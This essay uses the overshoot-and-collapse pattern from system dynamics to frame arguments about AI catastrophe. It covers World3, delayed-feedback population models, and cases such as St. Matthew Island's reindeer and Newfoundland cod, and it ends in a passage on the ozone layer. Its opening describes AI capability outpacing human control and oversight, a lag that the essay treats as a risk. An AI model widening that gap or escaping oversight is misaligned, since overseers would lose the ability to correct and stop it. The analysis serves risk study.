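# Overshoot and collapse as a pattern for arguments about AI catastrophe

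## World3 and the three causes of overshoot

Overshoot means growing past a limit without intending to. In *A Synopsis*, the summary of their 2004 book *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update*, Meadows, Randers and Meadows say it always has the same three causes. Something grows or changes fast, there is a limit beyond which it cannot safely go, and whoever or whatever should keep it inside the limit notices late, misreads what is happening, or responds too slowly. The three authors work in system dynamics, the study of how quantities change when they act on one another through loops of cause and effect, and they mean the claim to hold at any scale. Their own subject was the growth of population and industry on a finite planet.

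Many arguments about AI catastrophe describe a race between AI capability and human control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) compares capability (what AI systems can do that has consequences in the world) with control capacity (the combined ability of developers, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and stop those systems). A widening gap between the two does not by itself show that control is inadequate, according to the paper, but a lag arises when deployed systems change faster than anyone can assess the changes and respond. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models a similar race mathematically, in which AI capability grows without bound by a finite date while oversight, which receives a fixed share of the research labour, may or may not do the same.

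Meadows (2004), in *Facing the Limits to Growth*, introduces an extract from the book that makes a stronger claim, that the three causes are "necessary and sufficient to produce an overshoot". It is easy to accept that they are necessary, since a quantity can't overshoot if it stops growing, faces no limit, or is corrected instantly and accurately. It is more doubtful that they are sufficient, since a driver with slow reflexes can still stop at the line by braking early enough. Whether a quantity overshoots depends on how far it grows during the delay compared with the margin it had, and the list of causes specifies neither.

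Meadows and colleagues also use "delay" broadly, to cover inattention, faulty data, a false theory of how the system responds, deliberate efforts to mislead, and momentum. Some of these only slow the response, but waiting longer does not necessarily correct a false theory or a lie.

Most overshoots do little damage. For example, someone who stands up too quickly sways for a moment, and someone who has drunk too much sleeps late. When the stakes are higher, there are two possible outcomes according to the extract that Meadows introduces, a crash of some kind or a deliberate turnaround.

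### Stocks, flows, loops and delays

*Thinking in Systems*, a primer by Donella Meadows, uses a bank account to introduce the field's vocabulary. The money in the account is a stock, a quantity that accumulates over time. Wages, interest and spending are flows, the rates at which the stock fills or drains. Interest creates a reinforcing loop, a chain of causes in which an increase leads to further increase. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) gives the example of $100 at 7 percent interest. The account earns $7 in the first year and $7.49 in the second, and the balance doubles in about ten years.

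Now suppose the owner takes on extra hours when her balance runs low and drops them when it is high. That is a balancing loop, a chain of causes that pushes a quantity back toward a level. If she learns her balance only from a monthly statement, the loop has a delay, and she can keep spending for weeks after the money runs out.

Reinforcing loops make delays dangerous because the growth they produce looks harmless for a long time. The 1972 book illustrates this with a French children's riddle. A lily on a pond doubles in size every day and will cover the water in thirty days. The owner decides to cut it back once it covers half the pond, which happens on day twenty-nine and leaves only one day to act.

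Delays can also make balancing loops overshoot in both directions. In a shower with a long pipe between the tap and the shower head, the bather turns up the hot water, feels no change, turns it up again, gets scalded, and then makes the same mistake with the cold. Players of the simulation game *World of Showers* face this task and often overshoot and undershoot repeatedly.

Reacting faster can make overshoot worse. *Thinking in Systems* simulates a car dealer who tries to keep ten days' worth of sales on the lot. Customer demand rises by 10 percent and stays there. With no delays in the model, the stock of cars adjusts smoothly. Donella Meadows then adds three delays: the dealer averages sales over five days before trusting a trend, makes up a third of any shortfall with each order, and waits five days for the factory to deliver. The stock now swings widely around its target. When the dealer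 cuts her averaging period to two days, the swings get slightly worse. When she instead makes up shortfalls over two days rather than three, they get much worse. The swings shrink when she slows down and makes up shortfalls over six days. She had been overreacting to outdated information, and the delay that mattered most was the factory's, which she could not change. This result applies to a system that fluctuates around a target, so it would not apply to the lily pond, where there is nothing to overreact to and every lost day matters.

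Large stocks also add delays, because they can fill or drain only as fast as their flows allow. The pollutants that destroy the ozone layer took decades to build up in the stratosphere and will take decades to clear. The same slowness can also protect a system by giving people time to change course. For example, people can pump groundwater faster than it recharges for a long time before they damage the aquifer.

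### The World3 model

World3 is a computer model of the world's population, industry, food, resources and pollution. Its origins go back to April 1968, when Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrial manager, brought thirty scientists, economists, industrialists and civil servants from ten countries to a meeting in Rome. The group became the Club of Rome, an informal association concerned with long-term global problems. Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a pioneer of system dynamics, presented a prototype global model at a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1970. An MIT team under Dennis Meadows, funded by the Volkswagen Foundation, then spent about two years developing it into World3.

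Two reinforcing loops drive growth in the model. Births add people who will have children themselves, and investment turns part of each year's industrial output into new factories and machines, which produce more output. Deaths and depreciation are the balancing loops that counteract this growth. Most of the hundred or so remaining causal links connect population and industry through the other three sectors. A larger population has less food per person, which raises the death rate, and industrial growth adds pollution, which cuts harvests and shortens lives. As mines run down, each tonne of metal takes more capital to extract, so less capital is left for everything else. Some links act with a delay, such as the effect of rising income on the number of children families want, which takes a generation or two in the model.

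World3 is very coarse. The 1972 version has a single world population with no national borders, a single class of long-lived pollutants, and one generalised resource that stands in for every mineral and fuel. Even the later versions leave out war and corruption, which Meadows and colleagues think probably makes the model too optimistic.

The numbers behind the links also vary in quality. For resource use, the team drew on the history of steel and copper consumption in the United States, where use per person rose steeply with income and then levelled off. For the effect of pollution on life expectancy, they had almost no global data and used what they called a best guess, that ten times the current pollution would barely reduce life expectancy but a hundred times would reduce it a great deal. They kept the guess because other plausible curves did not change the overall pattern of the run.

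That pattern is clearest in what Meadows and colleagues called the standard run, which covers the years 1900 to 2100 and assumes no great change in human values or how the world economy works. Up to 1970 the simulated world broadly matches the real one, with population rising from 1.6 to 3.5 billion. About 95 percent of the original resources are still in the ground in 1970, but they then fall quickly because population and output per person are both still growing. Extraction takes a rising share of capital until investment can no longer keep up with depreciation. Industry shrinks, and farms and hospitals decline with it because they have come to depend on its fertilisers, fuel and equipment. Population keeps rising for a while because so many people are young, then falls as food and medical care run short.

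The team then doubled the resources in the model, in case they had underestimated them. In that run, industry grows larger and releases more pollution than the environment can absorb. Harvests fail, the death rate jumps, and the world still collapses, this time because of pollution. This is the best evidence in the book that the pattern does not depend on one doubtful number, but it is evidence only about the model. The record of World3 and the work of its critics bear on whether the real economy has the same structure.

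*The Limits to Growth* does not claim to forecast dates. It deliberately omits the vertical scales from its graphs and describes the curves as indications of "behavioral tendencies only". It compares this to predicting the path of a ball thrown straight up. Anyone can say that the ball will rise, slow down and fall back, and that it will not go into orbit, but saying when and where it will land takes precise information about the ball, the wind and the throw. The book argues that the structure of a system's feedback loops determines whether it oscillates, levels off or collapses, while the exact numbers determine when.

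*Thinking in Systems* proposes three questions for any model like World3. Are the driving factors likely to unfold this way? If they did, would the system react this way? What is driving the driving factors? Any answer to the first is a guess about the future. A good model is useful for answering the second, and the third tests whether the model's boundaries are in the right place. A reader can therefore accept that World3 responds realistically to unchecked growth while doubting that growth will go unchecked.

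The team was not always this modest. The 1972 book also states, "with some confidence", that population and industrial growth will stop within a century at the latest unless the present system changes in some major way. In 2004 Meadows wrote that it would take decades to judge the accuracy of "our forecasts", and in *Growing, Growing, Gone*, an interview with the Great Transition Initiative, he said that those forecasts had generally come true. Such statements gave some encouragement to readers who took World3 for a timetable, but it is probably best read as supporting a conditional claim about the shape of the curve, with a very loose outer date.

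*The Limits to Growth*, published in 1972, became a bestseller and was translated into more than thirty languages. Its four authors believed at the time that the world was still within its carrying capacity, the level of a growing stock that its surroundings can support indefinitely. Twenty years later, three of them, Meadows, Meadows and Randers, published *Beyond the Limits*, using an updated model and more data. *Beyond the Limits* concluded that the use of many resources and the output of many pollutants had already passed sustainable rates.

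Two World3 runs also show the effect of responding late. In the first, families choose to have two children on average from 1995, people accept a ceiling on consumption, and cleaner technologies arrive after a development delay of twenty years. Population settles at just under 8 billion with a comfortable standard of living. In the second, the same policies start twenty years later, and the simulated world can no longer avoid collapse.

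*The 30-Year Update* followed in 2004 with ten scenarios and a gloomier tone. Donella Meadows had died in 2001, but her co-authors kept her name first on the cover. The model had changed little. Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, describes the latest version as the 1992 recalibration with two variables added in 2004.

### Four ways of meeting a limit

Collapse is one of four paths that Meadows and colleagues say a growing quantity can take as it approaches its carrying capacity. They give the conditions for each.

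| Path | Warning and response | The limit |
|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | Not yet needed | Far away, or rising faster than the growing quantity |
| Smooth levelling off | Prompt and accurate, or growth stops by choice well below the limit | Within reach, never exceeded |
| Overshoot and oscillation | Late | Withstands overuse, or recovers quickly |
| Overshoot and collapse | Late | Suffers irreversible damage from overuse |

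Much of the dispute over *The Limits to Growth* concerns the first row. Someone who expects technology to keep raising the limits faster than the economy grows can accept the rest of the table. The second row qualifies the claim that the three causes are sufficient for overshoot. A population or an economy that stays well below its limit can level off smoothly even if its warnings are slow. The 1992 text makes a similar concession when it calls a system with delays, thresholds and erosion "literally unmanageable" but excepts one that looks far ahead and tests its limits very slowly.

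The last two rows have the same entry in the middle column because both involve growth, a limit and a late response. They differ in what overuse does to the limit, so the three causes explain overshoot but not collapse. To explain collapse, the authors add erosion, which is damage to the carrying capacity caused by exceeding it. Collapse is the steep fall that follows once the overshoot has worn away whatever was supporting the growth. The 1972 book gives the example of deer and goats that, without predators, overgraze their range until they destroy the vegetation. The Systems Thinker's *Scenarios of the Future*, a review of the 2004 edition, uses alcohol to illustrate the difference. Drinking too much on one evening is overshoot, while drinking so heavily that the liver never fully recovers is collapse, because moderation afterwards does not restore the old capacity.

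World3 contains two versions of this loss of carrying capacity. In the run with doubled resources, pollution exceeds what the environment can absorb and saturates the processes that absorb it, which is erosion in the strict sense. In the standard run, industry uses up a stock of minerals and fuels that has been shrinking since 1900, long before the simulated world is in trouble. The Limits to Growth (1972) counts that as a loss of carrying capacity too, but it comes from ordinary use and would happen, more slowly, in a world that never overshot. An argument that applies the pattern to another subject needs a counterpart to one of these losses to reach collapse, since fast growth, a limit and a slow response lead only to overshoot.

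## How growth, a limit and delay produce overshoot, and erosion produces collapse

Models far smaller than World3 can separate the causes of overshoot from the causes of collapse. The simplest describes one population growing in a place with limited room. Adding a delay, and then damage to whatever the population lives on, shows what each one does. Most of this mathematics comes from population biology, so the examples are water fleas, flies and deer, but it holds for any stock that grows in proportion to its own size.

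### Growth that levels off

Without a limit, the equation is

dN/dt = rN

where N is the size of the population, dN/dt is the rate at which it changes, and r is births minus deaths per head when nothing holds the population back. The population grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69/r units of time (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2).

In the 1830s the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst added a limit and obtained the logistic equation:

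dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the carrying capacity, and the bracket limits growth. The bracket is almost 1 while the population is small, falls to a half when the population reaches half of K, and reaches zero at K. A population that starts small therefore follows an S-shaped curve that gets ever closer to K. If the population starts above K, the bracket is negative and the population shrinks towards K.

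A logistic population can't overshoot its carrying capacity, K, however fast it grows. To pass K, it would have to be still growing when it got there, but growth at K is zero. Raising the growth rate, r, tenfold only brings the population to the same level ten times sooner. Changing how sharply growth slows as the population nears K makes no difference either. Arino, Wang and Wolkowicz (2006), in *An alternative formulation for a delayed logistic equation*, recall the general rule that if a single quantity's rate of change depends only on its present value, the quantity never reverses direction. Overshoot therefore needs either a rate that depends on the past or a second quantity.

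### A brake that acts late

The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson brought in the past in 1948. Ruan (2006), in *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics*, explains the idea with *Daphnia*, the water flea. The food available while the eggs are forming determines how many a female produces. By the time they hatch, other females have released their young too, and the food may no longer be there. Hutchinson's equation, or the delayed logistic equation, differs from Verhulst's in one place:

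dN/dt = rN(t)[1 − N(t − T)/K]

The brake now depends on the size of the population a time T ago.

When the population reaches K, the bracket still contains the smaller population from T earlier, so growth continues. Growth stops T later, when the bracket reaches zero and the population is above K. The population then falls back to K and keeps falling for another T before it recovers. Because the growth rate can never exceed r, the peak is at most 2K if the delay is one doubling time and 4K if it is two. The actual peak is lower because the bracket is already below 1 when the population reaches K, which slows growth.

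Not every delay causes overshoot, however. What matters is the product rT, which compares the delay with the speed of growth. To find the thresholds, write N = K + X, where X is a small deviation from the carrying capacity. Leaving out the very small terms gives

dX/dt = −rX(t − T)

and trying a solution of the form X = e^(λt) gives λ = −re^(−λT).

If λ is a negative real number, the deviation shrinks steadily and never changes sign, so there is no overshoot. With s = −λT, the condition becomes se^(−s) = rT. The left side is largest at s = 1, where it equals 1/e, or about 0.37, so a real solution exists only while rT is at most 1/e. Above that value every λ is complex, and the population swings from one side of K to the other. The swings die out as long as every λ has a negative real part. As rT increases, a real part first reaches zero when λ = iν, which requires νT = π/2 and ν = r, so rT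 = π/2, or about 1.57. A full swing then takes 4T. When rT is larger than π/2, small swings grow until the population settles into a lasting cycle.

Shizuo Kakutani and Lawrence Markus proved the 1/e threshold in 1958. Liz (2014), in *Delayed Logistic Population Models Revisited*, traces the π/2 threshold to N. D. Hayes, although Hutchinson had already stated it without proof. Both calculations cover only small deviations, so they don't settle whether a population that starts far from K could cycle forever at an rT below π/2. Edward Wright proved in 1955 that it could not for rT up to 1.5, and conjectured that the same holds up to π/2. A partly computer-assisted proof extended the result to 1.5706 in 2014, according to *Global stability of Wright-type equations with negative Schwarzian* (2025). Van den Berg and Jaquette (2017) proved the remaining cases in *A proof of Wright's conjecture*.

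The thresholds are easier to use in doubling times, which means dividing rT by 0.69.

| rT | Delay, in doubling times | Path of a population growing from a small start |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.37 | Up to 0.53 | Levels off at K without crossing it |
| 0.37 to 1.57 | 0.53 to 2.3 | Overshoots, then settles at K after shrinking swings |
| Above 1.57 | Above 2.3 | Overshoots and cycles around K indefinitely |

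Whether a delay is long or short therefore depends on the growth rate. A correction that takes five years is quick enough to prevent overshoot in a population that doubles every ten years. If the population doubles every five years, the same correction causes an overshoot, and if it doubles every two years, the cycles never end. Ruan simulates two cases with r = 0.15, a doubling time of about 4.6. The swings fade with a delay of 8 (1.7 doubling times) and continue with a delay of 11 (2.4 doubling times). For AI, the two numbers to find would be the doubling time of capability and the time a correction takes to work.

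Since only the product rT matters, slower growth is as good as a faster response. Liz analyzes the effect of continually removing a fixed share of the population, as in fishing or pest control, which lowers the net growth rate without changing the delay. With r = 2 and T = 2, rT is 4 and the population cycles. Removing animals at a rate of about 1.2 per head stops the lasting cycles, but the population settles at only 39 percent of K. By the same formula, preventing any overshoot would take a removal rate of about 1.8 and leave 9 percent of K, and at a rate of 2 the population dies out. Slowing growth works in this model, but when the delay is long it leaves a much smaller population.

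A second check on growth that acts immediately also helps. Ruan considers a population that responds partly to its present size and partly to its past size. If the immediate response is at least as strong as the delayed one, the population eventually settles, however long the delay is, though it may still overshoot first.

A delay produces overshoot only if it is in the process that slows growth. Arino and colleagues instead put it in the growth term, so that births depend on how many animals were alive a time T ago and have survived since, while deaths and crowding act immediately. The population in this model never oscillates. A longer delay lowers the level at which it settles, and if the delay is too long, the population dies out because too few animals live long enough to contribute to growth.

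The thresholds of 0.53 and 2.3 doubling times are probably best treated as rough guides, since another equation for the same kind of process would give other numbers. In the 1950s the entomologist A. J. Nicholson kept Australian sheep blowflies for nearly two years and saw their numbers rise and fall every 35 to 40 days. Hutchinson's equation reproduces a 40-day cycle if the delay is about 9 days, but the real delay, roughly the time a larva takes to become an adult, is about 15. Ruan describes how William Gurney and colleagues removed the discrepancy in 1980 by modelling births and deaths separately. Their equation also has a critical delay above which cycles persist, but its value is different. The blowflies are still good evidence that late feedback can cause lasting cycles.

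Hutchinson's equation does not produce collapse, however long the delay. Liz notes that every solution stays bounded and ends up either at K or in a regular cycle. After a fall, once numbers have been low for a time T, the population grows again at nearly its full rate. When the delay is long, the troughs become very deep, and a real population can die out in one. Arino and colleagues quote Hutchinson's view that an oscillating population is probably less likely to survive indefinitely than a stable one, so that natural selection would tend to shorten the delays. But such an extinction is due to bad luck at a low point, and the habitat is undamaged.

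### A stock that consumes its support

The population in Hutchinson's equation recovers because K never changes. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Hutchinson equation* states the assumption that the food supply regularly restores itself to a certain level. *Relationships between the delayed chemostat and the delayed logistic equation* (2015) notes that Hutchinson did not model the resource explicitly. The next step is to include the resource as a second stock that the population can run down.

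Breierova (1997), in *Generic Structures*, a teaching paper written at MIT under Jay Forrester, builds the smallest model of this kind. Let N be the growing stock, R the resource it lives on, and R₀ the normal amount of that resource. Her equations then amount to

dN/dt = cN − mN × f(R/R₀)

dR/dt = −qN × g(R/R₀)

The term cN is the inflow to the stock and forms a reinforcing loop. She sets c at 0.25, so each unit of stock adds a quarter of a unit per unit of time. The term after the minus sign is the outflow. When the resource is plentiful, the stock loses a fraction m = 0.1 of itself per unit of time. The multiplier f raises this loss as the resource runs down. It is 1 when the resource is full, 1.45 when half is left, 3 when a fifth is left, and 10 when nothing is left. Consumption shrinks the resource by q per unit of stock in normal times. The multiplier g lowers consumption as the resource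 becomes harder to get, but it stays above 0.9 until half the resource is gone.

At the start the stock grows at 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 and doubles every 4.6 units of time. When half the resource is gone, losses have risen only to 0.145, and the stock is still growing at 70 percent of its original rate. It peaks at time 18, when f reaches 2.5 and losses match the inflow. By then only about 26 percent of the resource is left. The stock, now at its largest, keeps consuming the resource, so losses keep rising and the stock falls towards zero. It can settle only at zero, because any remaining stock keeps using up the resource.

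These equations contain no T, and every rate depends on present values. Overshoot is still possible because there are two stocks, the population and the resource. The resource level reflects all past consumption, so the population's losses depend on that whole history. A slowly draining resource therefore acts as a delay. Breierova says that the resource need not be nonrenewable but should "at least be slow to regenerate". If it recovered almost at once, its level would depend only on the present population. Losses would too, as in the logistic equation, and the population would level off.

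Breierova's deer model has a resource that regrows. It starts with 100 deer and 10,000 units of vegetation. Each deer eats one unit a year, births add 50 percent a year, and deaths take 10 percent when food is plentiful. The vegetation grows by 10 percent a year, so the original 10,000 units can feed 1,000 deer indefinitely. For the first seven years or so, the vegetation increases because the herd eats less than grows back. It stops increasing when there are about 1,500 deer, which eat exactly the new growth. They are well fed and still increasing by 40 percent a year, so by year ten there are about 5,400 of them. The vegetation is then back to its original amount, where it regrows only enough to feed 1,000 deer, and it is falling fast. The herd peaks around year 12, when the death rate has risen to equal the birth rate. By then, about a fifth of the original vegetation is left, and it regrows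 by roughly 200 units a year while the herd numbers several thousand.

This is erosion in the strict sense, but it need not be permanent. Once most of the deer have died, the vegetation starts to grow back, and if a few deer survive, the sequence can repeat. The population cannot recover if the vegetation doesn't regrow at all.

In the oil-field model, the oil does not regrow. A field starts with one well and a billion barrels, and each well can pump a million barrels a year. Each year, companies add 25 percent to the number of wells and close 5 percent. As the reserves fall, each well yields less, owners close more wells, and drilling slows. The field shuts down with three-quarters of the oil still in the ground, because the pumps rely on underground pressure that is mostly gone once a quarter of the oil is out. Collapse can therefore come before the resource runs out, once the remainder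 costs too much to extract, which is also how World3's mines fail in the standard run.

Strictly, an oil field's carrying capacity is zero, because no number of wells can pump from it indefinitely. As with World3's minerals, growth only makes the rise and fall faster and the peak higher, so that many wells close within a few years instead of a few wells pumping for decades.

Growth can be slow by human standards and still end in collapse. One of Breierova's exercises models the Maya, using a newspaper account in which the population doubled every 408 years. In her run, the population grows for about seventeen centuries, then collapses within about one century. Crowding does almost no harm until the population is about twenty times as dense as at the start. Near 29 times the starting density, a further rise of less than 4 percent quadruples the harm, and that rise takes only about twenty years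 at this growth rate. The environment also takes up to twice as long to recover once it is badly damaged. Breierova chose these curves to reproduce the account, so the run isn't evidence of why Maya cities declined. It shows that a sharp threshold can make a slow process dangerous, because most of the damage happens during a small part of the growth.

The constants in the general model are arbitrary too, as Breierova says. She reports that the shape of the consumption curve makes little difference as long as consumption falls when the resource does. The shape of the loss curve matters more, especially how high it goes.

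### A population that changes its own carrying capacity

A population can also raise its limit. Farmers clear and irrigate land, and firms invent machines. To cover both directions, Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2009), in *Punctuated Evolution due to Delayed Carrying Capacity*, return to the logistic equation and let K vary. In convenient units, their main case is

dN/dt = rN(t)[1 − N(t)/K(t)], with K(t) = A + bN(t − T)

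A is the capacity that nature provides, and b is the effect of each past member of the population on today's capacity. The population creates capacity if b is positive and destroys it if b is negative. Unlike in Hutchinson's equation, members compete with one another immediately, but their activity affects capacity only after a delay.

When T is very long, the population has time to settle at one capacity before the capacity changes again. Each new capacity is then A plus b times the previous one. The table shows the results for A = 3 and a starting population of 1.

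| b | Capacity in successive periods of length T | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 7, 10, 13, 16 ... | Growth without limit, in steps |
| 0.5 | 3.5, 4.75, 5.38, 5.69 ... | Rises in steps to 6 |
| −0.66 | 2.34, 1.46, 2.04, 1.65 ... | Alternates and settles at 1.81 |
| −1.25 | 1.75, 0.81, 1.98, 0.52, 2.35, 0.06, 2.92, then below zero | Extinction |

In simulations by Yukalov and colleagues with b = −1.25 and a delay of 20/r (about 29 doubling times), the population dies out during the eighth period.

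The table also shows why −1 is the dividing line. If each member destroys less than one unit of capacity, each error is smaller than the last, and the population settles however long the delay is. The errors grow if each member destroys more than one unit. A large population then reduces the capacity left for its successors, the small population that follows lets the capacity recover, and the next peak is higher, until one peak destroys all the capacity.

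Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2012), in *Extreme events in population dynamics with functional carrying capacity*, map the outcomes of strong destruction at shorter delays more fully. Their results assume that the population starts small enough for the capacity to be positive. A more destructive population can survive less delay. With b = −1.25, the population settles after some swings if the delay is shorter than about 4.8 doubling times. With b = −2, the delay must be shorter than about 1.7 doubling times. At longer delays the swings persist, and above a second threshold, which the researchers can find only numerically, the population goes extinct.

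Without delay, even a very destructive population levels off. The equation then contains a single quantity whose rate of change depends only on its present value, so it cannot overshoot, for the same reason the logistic equation cannot. Damage that the population feels immediately lowers the level at which it settles from A to A/(1 − b), but does not lead to collapse.

When b is positive, the delay does not cause overshoot. The population grows to the current limit, stays there until its earlier work raises that limit, and then grows again, so it rises in steps without exceeding its capacity. Doubters of *The Limits to Growth* expect this kind of continued growth, but it lasts indefinitely only if b is at least 1, meaning that each member adds at least as much capacity as it uses. If b is positive but less than 1, growth ends at a level above the initial limit. The 2009 paper notes that charts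 of urban population and energy use resemble its rising steps, but this is weak support because the comparison is by eye and many other processes produce steps.

It is also unclear which sign b has for a real society. The 2012 paper gives the example of fossil fuels, which have raised the number of people the world can support while warming the climate and acidifying the oceans. The model combines such effects into a single b and uses a single T, even though the effects arrive at very different times. If the benefits come first and the damage later, a society could look like the creative case for a long time.

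The extinctions also need a caveat, because in this model the capacity can fall to zero and even below, where it has no meaning. In some runs that start with a negative capacity, the population grows to infinity in a finite time. Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2014), in *Population Dynamics with Nonlinear Delayed Carrying Capacity*, consider most such results unrealistic and say they resemble mathematical artifacts. They replace the straight line with K = e^(bN(t − T)), which can become very small but never reaches zero. The population then no longer goes extinct in the destructive case. It still settles at a steady level if destruction is weak, but cycles forever if destruction is strong and the delay is long. In the most extreme runs, it alternates between long periods near zero and long periods near its maximum.

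In both versions, the capacity depends only on the population at one moment in the past, so when the population drops, the capacity recovers fully one delay later. Such reversible damage produces collapse only if it can reduce the capacity to zero before recovery starts. In Breierova's oil field, by contrast, consumption accumulates and nothing reverses it.

### What overshoot and collapse each require

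Overshoot requires growth, a limit, and a brake on growth that depends on past conditions. That dependence can come from an explicit delay or from a second stock that changes slowly. In Hutchinson's equation, the delay must also exceed about half a doubling time, which supports the earlier doubt about whether growth, a limit and delay are sufficient for overshoot.

Delay alone produces oscillation. Collapse needs erosion too, and the erosion has to meet some conditions, which become visible when one ingredient is missing.

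| Missing ingredient | What happens instead of collapse |
|---|---|
| Damage to the limit | Overshoot, followed by swings that fade or persist (Hutchinson) |
| Delay or a slow second stock | Smooth levelling off, at a lower level if there is damage |
| Lasting damage | Repeated cycles, unless the capacity reaches zero first (Yukalov and colleagues) |
| Dependence on the damaged resource | Continued growth while the resource disappears |

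The last row is the easiest to overlook. In Breierova's model the stock falls only because its losses rise as the resource shrinks, and she calls this crucial. The losses must also rise enough. Her loss multiplier can reach 10, and the stock starts to fall when the multiplier passes 2.5. If it could never rise above 2, the stock would still grow at 0.05 per unit of time after using up the resource, even as anything else that relied on the resource collapsed.

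## How well the pattern has held outside AI

A modeller chooses whether overuse damages the limit and how heavily the growing stock depends on it. Researchers studying real cases have to establish both from evidence, and even the textbook cases are harder to interpret than a model's curves. There is good data on a reindeer herd, a cod population and the ozone layer, and World3's projections can be compared with what has happened over more than fifty years.

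### The reindeer of St. Matthew Island

In August 1944 the US Coast Guard landed 29 young reindeer, 24 of them female, on St. Matthew Island in the Bering Sea as emergency food for the crew of a navigation station. The crew left without eating any. With no predators and plenty of lichen, the herd grew to about 1,350 by 1957 and 6,000 by 1963. The biologist David Klein, who had counted the animals in both years, returned in 1966 and found skeletons all over the tundra and 42 live reindeer. Only one was male, and he probably could not breed. The last reindeer died in 1981, according to the US Geological Survey's note *The Rise and Fall of St. Matthew Reindeer*.

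Klein thought that food, combined with the climate, had controlled the herd. By 1963 the reindeer had eaten almost all the lichen they relied on in winter, and adults weighed about 40 percent less than in 1957. The island became a standard example in system dynamics. isee systems' *Limits to Growth*, a tutorial from a company that makes modelling software, lists it among the classic cases and attributes the collapse to overpopulation and overgrazing.

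In 2005 the Canadian biologists Miller, Barry and Calvert re-examined Klein's data and disagreed with him. In *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, they argue that the winter of 1963–64 killed the herd and would have done so even if lichen had been abundant. Klein had reported that calves per 100 cows fell from 75 in 1957 to 60 in 1963, which suggested a food shortage. Miller and his colleagues trace the 75 to a small, biased sample that Klein himself had earlier rejected. His 1957 estimate for the whole herd was 60, so there was no decline. The herd also grew by about 28 percent a year between the two counts, close to the fastest rate known for North American caribou.

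Fast growth up to the last count is still compatible with overshoot, since Breierova's simulated deer also multiply quickly until shortly before their peak. The speed of the fall is better evidence that the weather was to blame. Hunger caused by crowding should thin a herd over several years, but nearly all of the 6,000 reindeer apparently died in one winter. A crash of this kind also doesn't require crowding. On Bathurst Island in the Canadian Arctic, 30, 78 and 83 percent of the caribou died in three successive winters of severe snow and ice, at densities below 0.2 animals per square kilometre, compared with 18 on St. Matthew.

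Klein later worked with two climatologists to reconstruct that winter. The Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* reports that they found record snow at the nearest weather station, almost constant windstorms in February and March 1964, and a wind chill that reached −57°C. They concluded that deep, crusted snow had cut the reindeer off from food that was already depleted. On this account, the herd's overgrazing had used up food that might have kept some animals alive through the winter.

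Both sides therefore accept that the weather triggered the crash, and Miller and colleagues accept that food would eventually have limited the herd. The two sides disagree about whether a well-fed herd would have survived. Nobody measured the snow on St. Matthew itself, so the question will probably stay open. The island is good evidence that a population can eat through its food supply while still growing fast, but weak evidence that this alone causes a sudden collapse.

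### Newfoundland cod

Northern cod, which live off Newfoundland and Labrador, once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) reconstructs their numbers back to 1954. The catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. The stock shrank until the late 1970s, recovered during the 1980s, and then fell to its lowest level in 1995, three years after the Canadian government imposed a moratorium on fishing. An observer in the mid-1980s could reasonably have called this overshoot and oscillation, because the stock had dropped and come back, and it began to look like collapse only after the second fall.

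The response was late partly because the information was wrong. *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse* (Walters and Maguire, 1996) describes how government scientists overestimated the stock during the 1980s and set quotas too high. They had relied in part on catch rates from commercial boats, which can stay high while the stock as a whole shrinks, because skilled crews with good equipment go where the remaining fish gather. In terms of the three causes of overshoot, this was as much a mistake in perception as a delay.

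Fishing was not the only cause of the collapse. According to the assessment, the rate at which adult cod died of natural causes rose from below 0.4 to 2.5 in around 1992 to 1994. These are continuous rates, so without fishing, about 67 percent of the fish would survive a year at 0.4 and only about 8 percent at 2.5. The water was extremely cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991. As on St. Matthew Island, bad conditions hit a population that people had assumed could sustain itself, and it is hard to say how much of the fall each factor explains.

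The stronger evidence for erosion comes from after the moratorium. Since 2004 fishing has removed less than 5 percent of adult cod a year, yet the stock was still small twenty years later. Capelin have never returned to their former numbers, and the wider ecosystem remains less productive than before the collapse. Reducing the pressure did not quickly restore the old capacity, which matches the theory, although a cold ocean could have the same effect as overfishing.

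The collapse was not permanent either. In 2004 Meadows and colleagues wrote that the cod might have been pushed to biological extinction. Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024, and by the start of 2026 the spawning stock had reached an estimated 542,000 tonnes, up from 284,000 in 2022. The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) calls this the largest cod spawning stock in the world. The assessment gives a 70 percent probability that the stock is in the "Healthy Zone."

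Oceana Canada, a conservation group, argues in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* that the stock's new status comes largely from lower benchmarks. The government's scientists partly agree. They have lowered their estimate of what the stock can sustain, so its status has improved more than the quantity of fish. But Oceana goes too far in saying that the amount of cod has not meaningfully increased, because the estimated tonnage has nearly doubled in four years. Canada has already raised the catch limit from 38,000 to just under 60,000 tonnes (VOCM, *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone’*, 2026). At a slightly higher catch of about 64,000 tonnes a year, the assessment gives a 44 percent chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026.

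Even with decades of surveys, then, scientists are still moving the line that separates safe from unsafe fishing.

### The ozone layer

The ozone layer is the clearest example of a deliberate turnaround. Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that damages living things. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and every country has since ratified it. Amendments later turned its modest first cuts into a phase-out.

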